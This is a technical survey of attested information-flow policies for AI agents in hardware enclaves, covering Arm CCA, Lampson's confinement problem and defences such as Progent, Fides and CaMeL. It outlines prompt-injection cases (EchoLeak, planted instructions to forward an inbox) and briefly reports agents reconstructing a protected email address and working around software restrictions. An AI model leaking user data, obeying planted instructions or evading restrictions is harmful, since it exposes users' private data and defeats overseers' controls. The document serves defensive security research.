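# Attested information-flow policies for AI agents in hardware enclaves

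## What an enclave protects and what it leaves open

A hardware enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), runs code in memory that the processor protects from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. Enclaves let people process private data on computers that somebody else owns and runs. Before sending anything secret, a remote party can ask for an attestation, a signed report of the enclave's software and configuration. These protections keep outsiders from reading the data, but they do not stop the code inside the enclave from sending it out. An attested information-flow policy is meant to prevent this by limiting where the enclave's data may go. Something other than the data-handling code enforces the limit, and a remote party can verify it.

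*Sharing is caring* (Al Sadi, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2026) motivates MICA, its extension of Arm's enclave design, with a case that shows the gap most clearly. A user sends private prompts to an agent written by one company, and the agent queries a large language model that belongs to another. Both programs are proprietary and run on the same cloud machine. The user trusts the agent's company but not the model's company, the two companies do not trust each other, and nobody trusts the cloud provider.

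In MICA's threat model, the client trusts each component to perform the function its vendor advertises, so it assumes that the model answers prompts. The client does not trust components to keep those prompts confidential. In that respect, MICA treats components as adversaries that may collude with the cloud provider, although a client may make an exception for a component it directly controls.

Real deployments have more parts than this. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026), in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, define an agentic system as one in which a language model plans, calls outside tools, reads and writes stored memory and coordinates with other agents to carry out multi-step tasks, with little or no human intervention between steps. A tool call is the agent's request for a program or outside service to act or return data, such as a web search, a database query, a file operation or code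 execution. The result goes back into the model's input, the model picks the next step, and the loop repeats. The connected components (agent program, model, tools, network service) make up an agent pipeline.

Every tool call moves data. If the user asks about a diagnosis and the agent searches the web for it, the search company now has the diagnosis. The user may have wanted that, and an agent that could never send data out would be of little use. But a useful search and a leak can look the same from outside.

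### What the enclave and its attestation cover

The host is the operating system, hypervisor and other software that allocate and schedule a machine's resources. On an ordinary rented machine, the host can read everything. An enclave prevents this. Some enclaves, such as those built with Intel's SGX, cover only part of an application. The more common kind today is the confidential virtual machine (CVM), an enclave the size of a whole virtual machine with its own operating system. Intel, AMD and Arm all support CVMs in some form. CVMs suit agents because existing software runs in them largely unchanged.

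*Enabling Realms with the Arm Confidential Compute Architecture* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines the two guarantees of Arm's version of an enclave. Confidentiality means that no other enclave and no untrusted system software can observe a change that the enclave makes to its private data. Integrity means that the enclave never observes a change to its private data that it did not make. The architecture does not guarantee availability. The host still allocates memory and processor time, and it can decline to run the enclave.

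These guarantees are of little use to a user who cannot tell a real enclave from a fake one. Attestation provides a way to check. *Elevating Security with Arm CCA*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, divides the process into three stages. First, the makers of the trusted hardware and firmware sign statements about each part. Next, the program in the enclave obtains a report, signed on the machine, that describes the platform and contains measurements of the program. A measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. Last, whoever receives the report checks it, usually with help from a verification service. Often a key server checks the report at start-up and releases the keys to the private data only if the report passes.

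So in the running example, the user can learn that the processor is genuine, that its firmware is a known version, and that the agent's enclave started from code with the expected hash. These checks rule out a cloud provider secretly replacing the agent with a modified copy.

Attestation does not show that the expected code is any good. Forough and colleagues point out that a model whose weights were poisoned during training will attest correctly, because the hash covers the poisoned weights. An agent with a badly specified goal will still pursue that goal inside the enclave. The attestation report describes the program's starting state, so it does not establish what the program does once it receives prompts and makes tool calls.

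### Why every line of code that can reach the outside matters

An enclave needs channels to return the results of its computation. A channel here is a path by which data can leave a component, either through memory that the component shares or through a transfer of execution to the host. CVMs use both kinds all the time. They reach the disk and the network through buffers that the host can read, call the host for services, and get part of their start-up information from it.

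The processor protects the enclave's private memory, but not data that the enclave's own code copies into a shared buffer. According to Al Sadi and colleagues, existing enclaves neither limit what may cross such channels nor attest any policy that would limit it, so the only way to be sure of confidentiality is to trust all the enclave code that can access them. That code becomes part of the trusted computing base (TCB), the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold.

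Relying on the code inside an enclave to protect the data it sends may be tolerable for a small, fixed program. Someone can read the code, check that it encrypts whatever it sends, and publish the hash. But a confidential virtual machine (CVM) contains an entire operating system with device drivers, plus whatever libraries the application uses. An auditor would have to read all of it, and read it again after every update. One bug in a driver that handles shared buffers is enough to leak the data.

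Encryption between the agent and the model only partly protects the user's data. If each has its own CVM and they encrypt everything they send each other, the host cannot read their messages. However, the model has to decrypt the prompts to answer them. The model company's code then has both the user's plain text and a working channel to the host, and the encryption does not stop it from sending the text over that channel.

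Arm was aware of this limit. Its security model for the architecture (Arm, 2021) sets the goal that an application should need to trust only itself and the parts of the system that deliver the guarantee. That is easy for a bank running its own program, but the user in the example would have to trust an application that includes a stranger's model. Li and colleagues used the Coq proof assistant to verify an early version of the firmware, in what they describe as the first proof of a confidential computing architecture's security guarantees. Their threat model explicitly assumes that a virtual machine does not reveal its own private data, whether on purpose or by accident. The proof therefore covers what others can do to an enclave, and does not rule out a model inside it sending the user's prompts to the model's maker.

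Agents make the assumption even harder to accept, because some of the code that will handle the data does not exist yet when the user checks the attestation. An agent may write a script to parse a spreadsheet, run it, and throw it away, or it may choose which of forty installed tools to call based on the contents of a web page. The launch measurement covers the agent program and the interpreter that runs the script, but it cannot cover the script itself. Trust in the agent's company also gives the user less assurance here, since the company did not write the script and has never seen it.

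An agent can leak data even if its vendor is honest. Forough and colleagues cite the 2025 exploit EchoLeak, in which a single malicious email could make Microsoft Copilot send out sensitive data without the user doing anything. Putting such an assistant in an enclave would keep the cloud provider from reading its memory, but the assistant could still leak data through its outputs and tool calls. Developers can use the agent's own software to restrict its permissions or attach information-flow labels to its data, but in an ordinary confidential virtual machine (CVM), users must then trust that software too.

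### How Arm CCA builds an enclave

MICA runs on the hardware and firmware of the Arm Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), whose design determines what an extension like MICA can add. Arm calls its confidential virtual machines realms.

CCA divides the machine into four worlds. A world is a security state of the processor together with the memory that belongs to that state. The host and all ordinary software run in the Normal world. The Secure world is older; it belongs to Arm's TrustZone and houses security services tied to the device's maker. Realms have the Realm world. The Root world holds the Monitor, a small piece of firmware that switches the processor from one world to another. Arm's *Learn the architecture* (2025) sets out which world can reach which memory:

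| Code running in | Normal memory | Secure memory | Realm memory | Root memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal world | yes | no | no | no |
| Secure world | yes | yes | no | no |
| Realm world | yes | no | yes | no |
| Root world | yes | yes | yes | yes |

CCA protects the user by preventing code in the Normal world from accessing Realm memory, as the "no" in the table shows. On most machines, a hypervisor can read the memory of any virtual machine beneath it because it has higher privilege. In CCA, higher privilege alone does not grant that access. The user is still exposed because code in the Realm world can write to Normal memory, as the third row shows, and the host can read all Normal memory. Arm says realms can write there because they may need to pass messages.

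Each 4-kilobyte block of physical memory, which Arm calls a granule, belongs to exactly one world at a time. The Granule Protection Table, which only the Monitor can change, records which world that is. On every memory access, the hardware translates the program's address into a physical one and then checks the table. If the table doesn't allow the access, the hardware raises a fault. Devices that read memory directly go through the same check.

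The table does not distinguish between realms, because they are all in the same world. The Realm Management Monitor (RMM) keeps the agent's realm separate from the model's. It is trusted firmware that runs in the Realm world with a hypervisor's level of privilege, and it controls the page tables that determine which physical memory each realm can access. The host decides how much memory a realm gets and when it runs, and the RMM carries out the host's requests if they are safe. This division keeps the RMM small; Arm's own version has no memory allocator.

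Going by the early firmware that Li and colleagues describe, a realm comes into being as follows.

1. The host picks pages of Normal memory and asks the RMM to delegate them to the Realm world. The RMM checks its own records, then asks the Monitor to change each page's entry in the protection table.
2. The host asks the RMM to turn some of these pages into the realm's descriptor, its page tables and the saved state of its virtual processors.
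3. The host supplies the realm's initial code and data. The RMM copies them into delegated pages and hashes them together with the addresses at which they will appear.
4. The host activates the realm. From this moment the initial measurement cannot change, and the host can add memory only at unused addresses and cannot choose what it contains.
5. The host schedules the realm like any other virtual machine. It can take a page back whenever it likes, but the RMM fills the page with zeros first, and a realm that then tries to use the missing page stops running.

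Hosts and realms communicate with the RMM through separate interfaces. All the host requests listed above go through the Realm Management Interface. A realm uses the Realm Services Interface to request an attestation report, accept a device, or change its own address space, including by sharing memory with the host. It uses the Realm Host Interface to request host services that need no help from the firmware. Code inside a realm can therefore routinely open and use paths to the host. The RMM would be a good place for an extension that restricts those paths, because it already sits between the realm and the host.

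Of all this, a remote party sees only the attestation token. In its RMM specification, Arm (2024) splits the token into two signed parts, one for the platform and one for the realm. The platform part identifies the hardware, its lifecycle state and the measurements of its firmware. The realm part contains the Realm Initial Measurement and four Realm Extensible Measurements. A separate key signs each part, and the platform part includes a hash of the realm part's public key, so nobody can attach a good platform report from one machine to a realm on another. The token also contains a challenge of up to 64 bytes that the remote party supplies, so a replayed token would have the wrong challenge.

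The initial measurement is a rolling hash. Each time the RMM performs one of the operations that count during construction, such as adding a page of data or a virtual processor that is ready to run, it computes

M(i) = H( D( M(i−1), … ) )

where H is the hash function, D is a record describing the operation, and M(i−1) is the measurement so far. Each value depends on the one before it, and so the order of operations matters as well as their content. The realm's owner and the host have to agree on the order in advance, or a perfectly good realm will produce a hash that the owner does not recognise.

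The extensible measurements start at zero, and the realm can add to them while it runs by sending a command to the RMM. They don't solve the problem of code that agents write at run time, even if the agent is set up to record a hash of each script before running it. The record depends on the agent's own code to make each entry, and a verifier has nothing to compare the hashes with, because nobody knew beforehand what the scripts would be. Even an accurate list of hashes therefore doesn't show where the user's prompts went. The realm part of the token has fields for the challenge, the measurements, the keys and a few identifiers, but none for the channels that the realm has open.

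### The confinement problem

The difficulty is much older than enclaves. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considers a customer who calls on a service, a program that someone else owns and that the customer has no reason to trust. Even if the service can touch only the data that the customer gives it, it may not do what its owner advertised, or it may pass the data to its owner. Lampson remarks that the first failure leaves evidence, because the customer gets wrong answers, but the second generally leaves none. The confinement problem is the problem of running such a service so that it cannot leak the customer's data. MICA's client makes the same distinction between the two failures, since it trusts a component to perform its advertised function but not to keep data confidential.

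Lampson sorts possible leaks into three kinds of channel. Storage channels use something the service can write and an outsider can read, such as a file. Legitimate channels are outputs the service is supposed to produce; his example is the bill, whose figures could encode something about the customer. Covert channels, such as a program's effect on system load, were never meant to carry information.

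Lampson's simplest solution is total isolation, where a confined program may call no other program. He says this works but is quite impractical, so he replaces it with a rule of transitivity. If a confined program calls an untrusted program, that program must be confined too. In the running example, restricting the agent is no use if the model can still send data to the host, because the agent passes its prompts to the model. Any serious policy for an agent pipeline has to follow the data past the first component.

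Two of Lampson's assumptions do not carry over to agents in the cloud. He needs a trustworthy supervisor, the equivalent of an operating system, to enforce the rules, but in a cloud the operating system belongs to the untrusted party. CCA's hardware and firmware can take over part of that role, which is a large part of the reason to revisit the problem. He also starts by requiring that a confined program remember nothing between calls, whereas agents keep histories on purpose. Confining an agent for a single request achieves little if it can remember the prompt and send it out later, so the restriction has to last as long as the agent does.

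Covert channels remained hard to close. Lampson thought a supervisor could mask them, though this might take a lot of resources, and suggested limiting their capacity as a less demanding alternative. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied in a 1975 paper that storage and legitimate channels can be closed with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert ones seems to impose an unreasonable penalty. Al Sadi and colleagues, who call their approach a modern take on Lampson's problem, divide the channels in much the same way. MICA restricts shared memory and transfers of execution to the host, and offers best-effort protection against covert use of those transfers. Its threat model excludes timing and the side effects of processor hardware.

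A policy can either track data or control the channels through which it moves. Operating systems such as HiStar and Asbestos track individual flows of information. An information-flow label, which records how secret or trustworthy a piece of data is, can travel with a prompt and with whatever a program derives from it. MICA instead controls which channels exist and ignores what moves through them. For example, its policy might give the model's realm a single channel, to the agent. The model could then send the prompts only to the agent through the channels that MICA controls, even if it copied or garbled them.

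The advantage of controlling channels is that nobody has to understand the code, including code that the agent has yet to write. But the control is coarse. A channel that is allowed to carry a weather query can also carry the diagnosis, and a policy that covers only channels cannot distinguish the two. Tracking can in principle distinguish them, but it needs a tracker that covers every flow and that everyone trusts. In the running example, some component must be allowed to communicate with the outside if the agent is to search the web at all. MICA calls such a component a gateway. The user must again trust its code, but that code can now be one small program with a narrow job instead of the whole pipeline.

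## Permissions and information-flow labels in the agent's own software

Developers can already restrict an agent with software that runs alongside it and needs no special hardware. A permission check examines a tool call and either allows or blocks it. A label system also considers where the data in the call came from. In principle, either can allow a weather query and block a search for the user's diagnosis, which a control over channels cannot do. But the user in the running example also worries that the cloud provider and the model's company may be able to bypass these controls and access the data.

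Most of these systems address a different attacker, an outsider who plants instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read. In this attack, called indirect prompt injection, the model may follow the planted text as if the user had written it. EchoLeak was an example. The usual test is AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and Slack. Researchers report the attack success rate, the share of attacked runs in which the agent does what the attacker wanted, and the utility, the share of user tasks that the agent completes.

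### Permission checks on tool calls

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks every tool call against a list of rules. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and sets conditions on the arguments, such as a fixed value, a numerical limit or a text pattern. Progent applies the rules that forbid before the rules that allow, and blocks any call that no rule matches.

In a worked example of Progent, a user asks the agent to do the tasks in Alice's email headed "TODOs for the week". At first the policy allows only a search for that email. The task is to post a summary of the user's recent emails to Slack, so the policy must expand to allow reading email and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the policy narrows to allow posts only to that name. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. No rule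 allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the call and returns an error message, and the agent goes on to post the summary.

A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as tool results come in. Those results may contain an attacker's text, which could trick the model into adding a permission. Progent therefore compares each proposed policy P′ with the current policy P. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that P allows, the comparison asks whether

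A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Progent uses an SMT solver, an automated tool for checking logical formulas, to determine whether a new policy allows anything the old one did not. If it allows nothing new, Progent adopts it immediately. Otherwise, the change needs approval from outside the model.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% and kept the agent about as useful as before. In this test, Shi and colleagues simulated a careless user with an approver that accepted every policy expansion. When a person reviewed the policies, no attack succeeded, and only 6% of the updates needed their approval.

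Progent's rules do not cover where an argument's value came from. The Slack rule in the example fixes the recipient but not the text of the message. That is harmless when the recipient is the user, but a rule that let the agent search the web with any query would also let it put the diagnosis in a query. Shi and colleagues accept this limit and treat attacks that use only the permissions a task needs as outside Progent's scope.

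Progent can run inside the agent's own process. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) put the check in a separate proxy between the agent and the services it uses, a design they call Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (OBPE). They work at the software vendor Redpanda, which has a production version, so the paper reports a vendor's results for its own design. It starts from the problem that agents borrow credentials that are too broad for the job. For example, an agent that should summarise the issues in one engineering project may hold a credential that can read many projects, and the service will accept all of those reads as valid.

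In OBPE, the proxy keeps the credential. When the agent makes a call, a connector translates it into typed terms that identify the actor, the action, and the records and fields involved. The platform supplies the agent's identity separately from the call's arguments, so the agent cannot impersonate another. The data owner sets the maximum permissions for any agent, and a policy for a particular agent can only restrict them further. The proxy can deny the call, hold it for an outside decision, or allow it, with or without narrowing the query first. It also edits the service's response before the model receives it, removing records and fields the agent should not see and masking secrets in the remaining text. Progent as tested has no equivalent of this response editing.

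Millstone and colleagues tested a simplified version on 71 tasks, using mock copies of two work-tracking services, Jira and ServiceNow. They ran each task three times under each of 17 combinations of model and protection, for a total of 3,621 trials. Two of the models came from OpenAI (GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini) and two from Anthropic (Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6). The team mainly compared agents that had six data-handling rules in their prompts with the same agents with the proxy added. A trial counted as a failure if protected data entered the model's context, if an exact protected value appeared in the final answer, or if a forbidden change went through on the mock service.

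The proxy reduced failures from 57.6% of trials to 0.2%. When each group of related tasks is weighted equally, the reduction is 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9). In 20 of the tasks, another model played an attacker who adapted to the agent's replies. This attacker caused a failure in 173 of 231 completed runs without the proxy and in 2 of 227 with it.

The written rules had a much narrower effect. They cut exact disclosures in final answers from 27.5% to 3.7%, but protected data still entered the model's context in 52.1% of trials, compared with 55.1% without the rules. The rules mostly kept data out of the answers after the model had received it, which would be too late for the user in the running example because the model's company could already have the data.

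The effect on usefulness is less clear. The share of tasks that a judging model counted as fulfilled fell from 79.1% to 60.9%, but some tasks asked for things the policy forbade. The share that agents completed both usefully and safely rose from 22.0% to 58.9%. Only five of the 71 tasks should have passed through the proxy unchanged, so the trial provides little evidence of how often OBPE would interfere with ordinary work.

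Across 1,065 trials with the full set of controls, four final answers contained a protected email address that the proxy had kept out of the agent's context. The agents had reconstructed it from information they were allowed to see. Agents also sometimes work around software restrictions, as one did in another of these trials.

### Secrecy labels, integrity labels and how they combine

A label system attaches two labels to each piece of data. The secrecy label records who may read the data, often as a list of people, and is meant to prevent leaks. The integrity label records whether to trust the data, which depends on whether an attacker could have written it. This label is meant to prevent a stranger's text from steering the agent.

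When a program combines two pieces of data, the result takes the stricter version of each mark. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, write the rule as

(R₁, t₁) ∧ (R₂, t₂) = (R₁ ∩ R₂, min(t₁, t₂))

where R is the set of permitted readers and t the level of trust. Suppose that a patient and her doctor may read a laboratory report, and that the patient and her employer may read her work calendar. A note that draws on both is for the patient only. If the note also draws on a public web page, it becomes untrusted as well, however reliable the report was. Combining data never adds a reader or raises the level of trust, so the labels can only get stricter as the agent works. Loosening one takes a deliberate exception.

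The agent's software uses the labels to decide whether a tool call may go ahead. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes two tests for its system, Fides. Fides allows a call with real consequences only if it is based on trusted data, and a call that sends information only if every recipient is permitted to read it. The second test cannot prevent an injection by itself, but it limits the damage, because a hijacked agent could send the data only to people already permitted to read it.

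### Why labels spread through a language model

In an ordinary program, a tracker can follow the data line by line. If a line adds two numbers, the sum depends only on those numbers. A language model produces its output from its whole context, and there is no reliable way to tell which parts of that context mattered. It is safest to assume that any output may depend on any input, so Fides gives a model's response the combined label of all the messages and tool descriptions that went into it.

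As a result, if the agent reads the diagnosis and later searches for tomorrow's weather in the same conversation, the weather query gets a label as strict as the diagnosis's, and the readers test blocks it even though it contains nothing private. Labels therefore distinguish the two searches only if the model wrote the weather query without the diagnosis in its context. An agent that reads one confidential file and one untrusted page may soon be able to do very little.

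Costa and colleagues mention a more permissive approach from earlier research but leave it out of Fides for simplicity. That approach estimates which messages influenced a response, then has the model generate the response again from those messages alone, which can justify a looser label.

Noninterference requires that secret data make no difference to anything an outsider can observe, including the agent's choice of tools. Costa and colleagues argue that enforcing this on an agent would come close to banning every publicly visible call after any call that might have read a secret. Fides instead enforces explicit secrecy, a weaker guarantee that covers data the agent passes directly to a tool but not what an observer might infer from the order of its calls.

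Labels also do not solve the problem of the four reconstructed addresses, because a value that a model works out from public data has a public label even if it matches a secret.

### CaMeL and Fides

Both systems deal with the spread of labels by keeping untrusted data away from the model that makes the decisions. CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, uses two models, in a design that *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends. A privileged model turns the user's request into a plan, written as a short program in restricted Python. A quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted text, but has no tools. An interpreter runs the plan and makes the tool calls. It uses variables to store what the quarantined model extracts, so instructions planted in an email cannot reach the privileged model.

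One example plan reads the messages in a group chat, has the quarantined model extract Bob's email address from them, and sends a message to that address. An attacker who has posted in the chat cannot add a step, because the plan already exists. But the attacker may be able to make the model extract the wrong address, and the plan then sends the message to the wrong person. The interpreter therefore records the sources and permitted readers of every value. Before each tool call, it runs a policy function that can refuse an address from an untrusted source.

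In published accounts, CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, but the accounts differ on how much it reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its task performance as comparable, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss of utility comparatively modest. CaMeL did worse in tests by other teams. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while Progent completed 59. CaMeL also completed fewer than half of the ordinary tasks tested in *Kairos* (2026).

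CaMeL's policy checks may be part of the explanation. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found that turning them on halved CaMeL's utility on AgentDojo's banking tasks. A utility figure for CaMeL is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which checks were running. The *SecureClaw* comparison also ran CaMeL's released code through an adapter, which may have caused it to fail some tasks.

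Fides, from Microsoft, keeps the usual loop in which a model picks one step at a time, and hides data from the model only where a label requires it. In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, a user asks the agent to summarise their top three emails and send them the summary on Slack. The message goes through the label check as follows.

1. The request counts as trusted and public, so the planning model's context starts with that label. The model calls the tool that reads the emails.
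2. The emails come back with labels. Their text is untrusted, since an outsider could have written it. The permitted readers of each email are its sender and its recipients.
3. These labels are stricter than the label of the context. Fides puts the emails in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name, so the context remains trusted.
4. The planning model asks a quarantined model to summarise the variable. The summary goes into a second variable with the combined label. It is untrusted, and if the three emails came from three different people who each wrote to the user alone, only the user may read it.
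5. The planning model proposes a Slack message to the user, with the second variable as its text. The policy engine checks that the choice of tool and recipient came from a trusted context, which it did. The text itself may be untrusted under a policy suited to messages. The engine also checks that the recipient is a permitted reader, and lets the message go.

If the user had wanted to send the summary to her manager, the readers test in step 5 would have blocked it, because the manager was not a party to the emails. The labels cannot show whether she was entitled to share the emails. An instruction planted in one of the emails could still spoil the summary, for instance by leaving it empty, but could not change who receives it.

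Some tasks require the planning model to learn something from the hidden data. If the user wants a calendar entry whenever an email asks for a meeting, the model has to know whether an email asks for one. Fides can make the quarantined model answer yes or no and reveal only that answer. The label then also records the value's type, and a policy may accept a yes or no from an untrusted email because one bit leaves very little room for a planted instruction. Label systems need deliberate exceptions like this, but Garby and colleagues object that they are hard to audit because someone reviewing a run cannot easily tell an intended release from a real leak.

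On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful injections against a basic agent without checks and none against Fides with them. A basic agent with the same checks also had none. What Fides adds is usefulness under the checks, as the share of tasks completed without an attack shows:

| Agent (GPT-4o) | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
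| Basic, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Fides, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

On average, Fides completed about 8 percentage points more of the tasks than the basic agent with checks, and 16 points more when both used OpenAI's o1. It was still far less useful than the unprotected agent. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Reading the file makes the context untrusted, and the check then blocks most banking actions, including payments. Costa and colleagues count this as intended behaviour. A bill that the user wants to pay gets the same label as one that an attacker wrote.

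The designs also differ in token use. For agents that operate a computer's screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports a token overhead of 1.88 times for a version based on CaMeL and 29.6 times for one based on Fides. The Fides version calls the planning model again, with the full history, at every step.

GPT-4o and o1 are old models, and Kravchenko and colleagues left AgentDojo out of their tests because frontier models resist its planted instructions without any defence. AgentDojo's attack figures are therefore a poor guide to current models. But enforcement is not redundant, because OBPE's trials found many failures in agents that were given written rules and, in most tasks, faced no adaptive attacker.

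### Memory, blocked calls and disclosure by request

Three systems from 2026 address problems that CaMeL and Fides leave open. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) covers agents that keep data between tasks. An agent might save an invoice that lists an attacker's bank account on Monday and pay it on Tuesday, when the user asks it to settle "the invoice we discussed yesterday". SPA stores each result with its label and restores the label when a later plan retrieves the value. The planning model can see a description of what is in memory, but not the stored contents.

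SPA also checks earlier. The planning model writes a complete plan before any tool runs, in a small language that makes every dependency explicit, and a verifier traces the labels through the plan step by step. A step that runs only when some condition holds also takes on the label of the data in that condition. SPA rejects an unsafe plan without letting the model revise it, because repeated attempts could let planted text in through the verifier's feedback.

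The attack success rate was zero on AgentDojo and 0.2% on a version that Girrens and Wang built from linked requests. The label checks reduced the share of tasks SPA completed from 53.0% to 29.0% on ordinary AgentDojo and from 62.5% to 35.3% on the linked version, mainly because many legitimate tasks require the agent to act on outside data. The same requirement limited Fides in banking.

Under the combining rule, one untrusted page can disable an agent's tools for the rest of a session. APPA, a system by Kravchenko and colleagues, responds to a blocked call with a list of ways to continue. Depending on the rule, the agent may have to complete a missing step first, get approval for that one call, or pass the data through a registered filter that removes the secrets. It can also open a side conversation to read an untrusted page and bring back only an answer of a fixed form, such as a number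 or a choice from a list. The main conversation's label can then stay the same if the deployment's policy accepts such answers as trusted. A malicious page could still cause a wrong answer in the right form.

Kravchenko and colleagues ran APPA with three current low-cost models and saw no successful attack in 1,320 guarded episodes. Utility ranged from 64.2% to 91%, depending on the model and the benchmark. Much of that utility depends on the remedies. On a set of office workflows, the agent using GPT-5.6 Luna completed 88% of tasks with all the remedies, 56.5% without side conversations, and 35.0% without the suggested remedies. No attack succeeded in any of these versions. But the team designed those workflows itself, and the episodes repeat only 20 to 24 task designs for each benchmark. APPA beat Fides in most comparisons, but the same team wrote the Fides policies, which did not express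 several of the rules in the office tasks.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case where a person asks the agent for somebody else's private data during what looks like normal work, without any planted instructions. Its system, FlowSeal, labels records by owner, using information that email and document systems already hold. Code outside the agent's context intercepts all outgoing messages and shared documents. It allows those sent to trusted recipients and blocks those sent to banned ones. For all other recipients, a separate language model checks the proposed text against the relevant protected records and outputs only whether the text is safe to release.

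FlowSeal uses that separate model to avoid the spread of labels. The weather query could pass because the model would compare it with the diagnosis and find no connection. However, the guarantee now depends on a language model's judgement, and Shim and colleagues' proof of confidentiality explicitly excludes the model's mistakes. In their tests, between 0% and 3.3% of sensitive items leaked, and the agent completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, against 75.9% for the best of the defences they compared. They also describe Fides as leaving enforcement to the language model, but in Costa and colleagues' design a deterministic policy engine makes the check.

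### What the checks depend on

All these systems can take the content or purpose of a call into account. Progent can allow Slack messages to one person during one task, and Fides can let a summary go to the user but not to her manager. Software checks would be the obvious choice if the user could be sure they would run as written.

Their threat models assume this. Millstone and colleagues assume that the platform, the proxy and its connectors are not compromised. Shim and colleagues exclude attackers who compromise the agent's infrastructure. On an ordinary rented machine, that infrastructure includes the host. A hostile host could read the prompts straight from memory, change a label from secret to public, or skip the check. None of this requires a tool call, so there would be nothing for the check to block.

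An enclave would keep the host out of the memory that holds the agent's prompts, but other code inside the enclave could still write them into a shared buffer without going through the policy engine. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) warn that enforcing policy only at tool calls can leave gaps, and they recommend fixed, predictable controls at several levels, from the application through the operating system to the hardware.

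Garby and colleagues found a similar problem within the tracking software itself. Label guarantees apply only where data is tracked, and they found leaks in CaMeL both inside its interpreter and at the boundary with the untracked code around it. In response, they designed a small programming language for agents and gave a computer-checked proof that its labels cover every program written in it. Their agent resisted attacks in 1,294 of 1,296 runs on the banking tasks and was about as useful as CaMeL with its policy checks switched off. The proof covers the language and its interpreter but not the operating system they run on, which must still be trusted.

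Fides assumes that no adversary can directly observe what the agent sends to the model, and by default it labels the user's messages as public. Neither fits the running example, where the user's messages are secret and the model's company is one of the adversaries. A deployer could label the prompts as secret and have Fides check queries to the model as well as tool calls. But Fides would then have to either withhold the prompts, which leaves the agent without a model, or send them and lose control of them.

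The user also needs evidence that the checks are in force. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works on recording and controlling what agents do, and found little reporting of records that are tamper-evident or backed by attestation. Without such evidence, a remote user has to trust the operator's claim that the policy engine is running and its rules are unchanged. Some designs therefore move software controls into attested enclaves. Omega does this with its tool policies, and Airlock does it with OpenShell, which restricts an agent's network and file access.

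## Trusted software inside the enclave in Ryoan and Omega

Moving the policy engine into the agent's enclave protects it from the host, but the engine also needs protection from the agent. If both have the same privileges and share memory, a faulty or hostile agent could change the rules or skip them. Another component inside the enclave has to isolate the engine from the agent, and the user has to trust that component.

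### Four conventional designs

Al Sadi and colleagues compare four ways to run the agent and the model in the running example.

| Design | Software the parties must trust | How the agent and model exchange messages |
|---|---|---|
| Separate CVMs | Everything in both CVMs | Encrypted, through the host |
| A sandbox in each CVM | Both sandboxes and both operating systems | Encrypted, through the host |
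| Several sandboxes in one CVM | One sandbox mechanism and one operating system | Unencrypted, inside the CVM |
| A privileged monitor in one CVM | The monitor | Through memory that the monitor lets them share |

Separate CVMs leave all the software in the TCB, and messages between them need encryption because they pass through the host. Earlier research that Al Sadi and colleagues cite found that copying and encrypting these messages can take up to half the processor's cycles.

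A sandbox is software that runs a program while limiting what it can do, such as which files it may open. Adding one to each CVM removes most of the application code from the TCB. The parties must still trust two sandboxes and two operating systems, often from different companies, and the messages still go through the host.

Moving everything into one CVM removes that detour. The agent and the model can exchange plaintext messages that the host never sees, and the parties need to trust only one operating system. But they have to agree on the CVM and its sandbox, and attest both, before anyone hands over secrets. This makes it hard for either company to update its software independently.

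In the last design, a monitor runs at a higher hardware privilege level than everything else in the CVM. AMD and Intel processors support such levels within a CVM and stop code at a lower level from reaching the memory of a higher one. The monitor keeps the components apart and handles their contact with the host. The parties have to trust the monitor instead of the operating system, and they need a second attestation for the components it hosts. The hardware also provides few compartments, and Intel's TDX has three besides the monitor's own.

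Several research systems isolate parts of a CVM from one another. Veil creates small enclaves inside AMD CVMs, VeriSMo protects trusted modules, and Erebor provides sandboxes on TDX. Al Sadi and colleagues object that such systems leave their guarantees implicit in the mediator's code. A remote user can learn from attestation which mediator is running, but would have to study its code to learn what it permits.

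### How Ryoan confines a module

*Ryoan* (Hunt, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) is an early case of the second design and predates language-model agents by several years. It was designed to let people use online services such as tax preparation or genetic screening without trusting the companies behind them. Ryoan runs each company's program, called a module, in a sandbox inside an Intel SGX enclave. Everyone involved has to trust Ryoan and SGX, but not the operating system, which stays outside the enclave.

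In one example, Alice sends her genetic data and medical history to 23andMe, which predicts her risk of various diseases. 23andMe turns the data into a list of health features and uses Amazon's machine-learning service to classify them. Alice trusts neither company, and 23andMe wants to keep secret how it chooses features. The example is hypothetical, but Hunt and colleagues built a working version with synthetic data.

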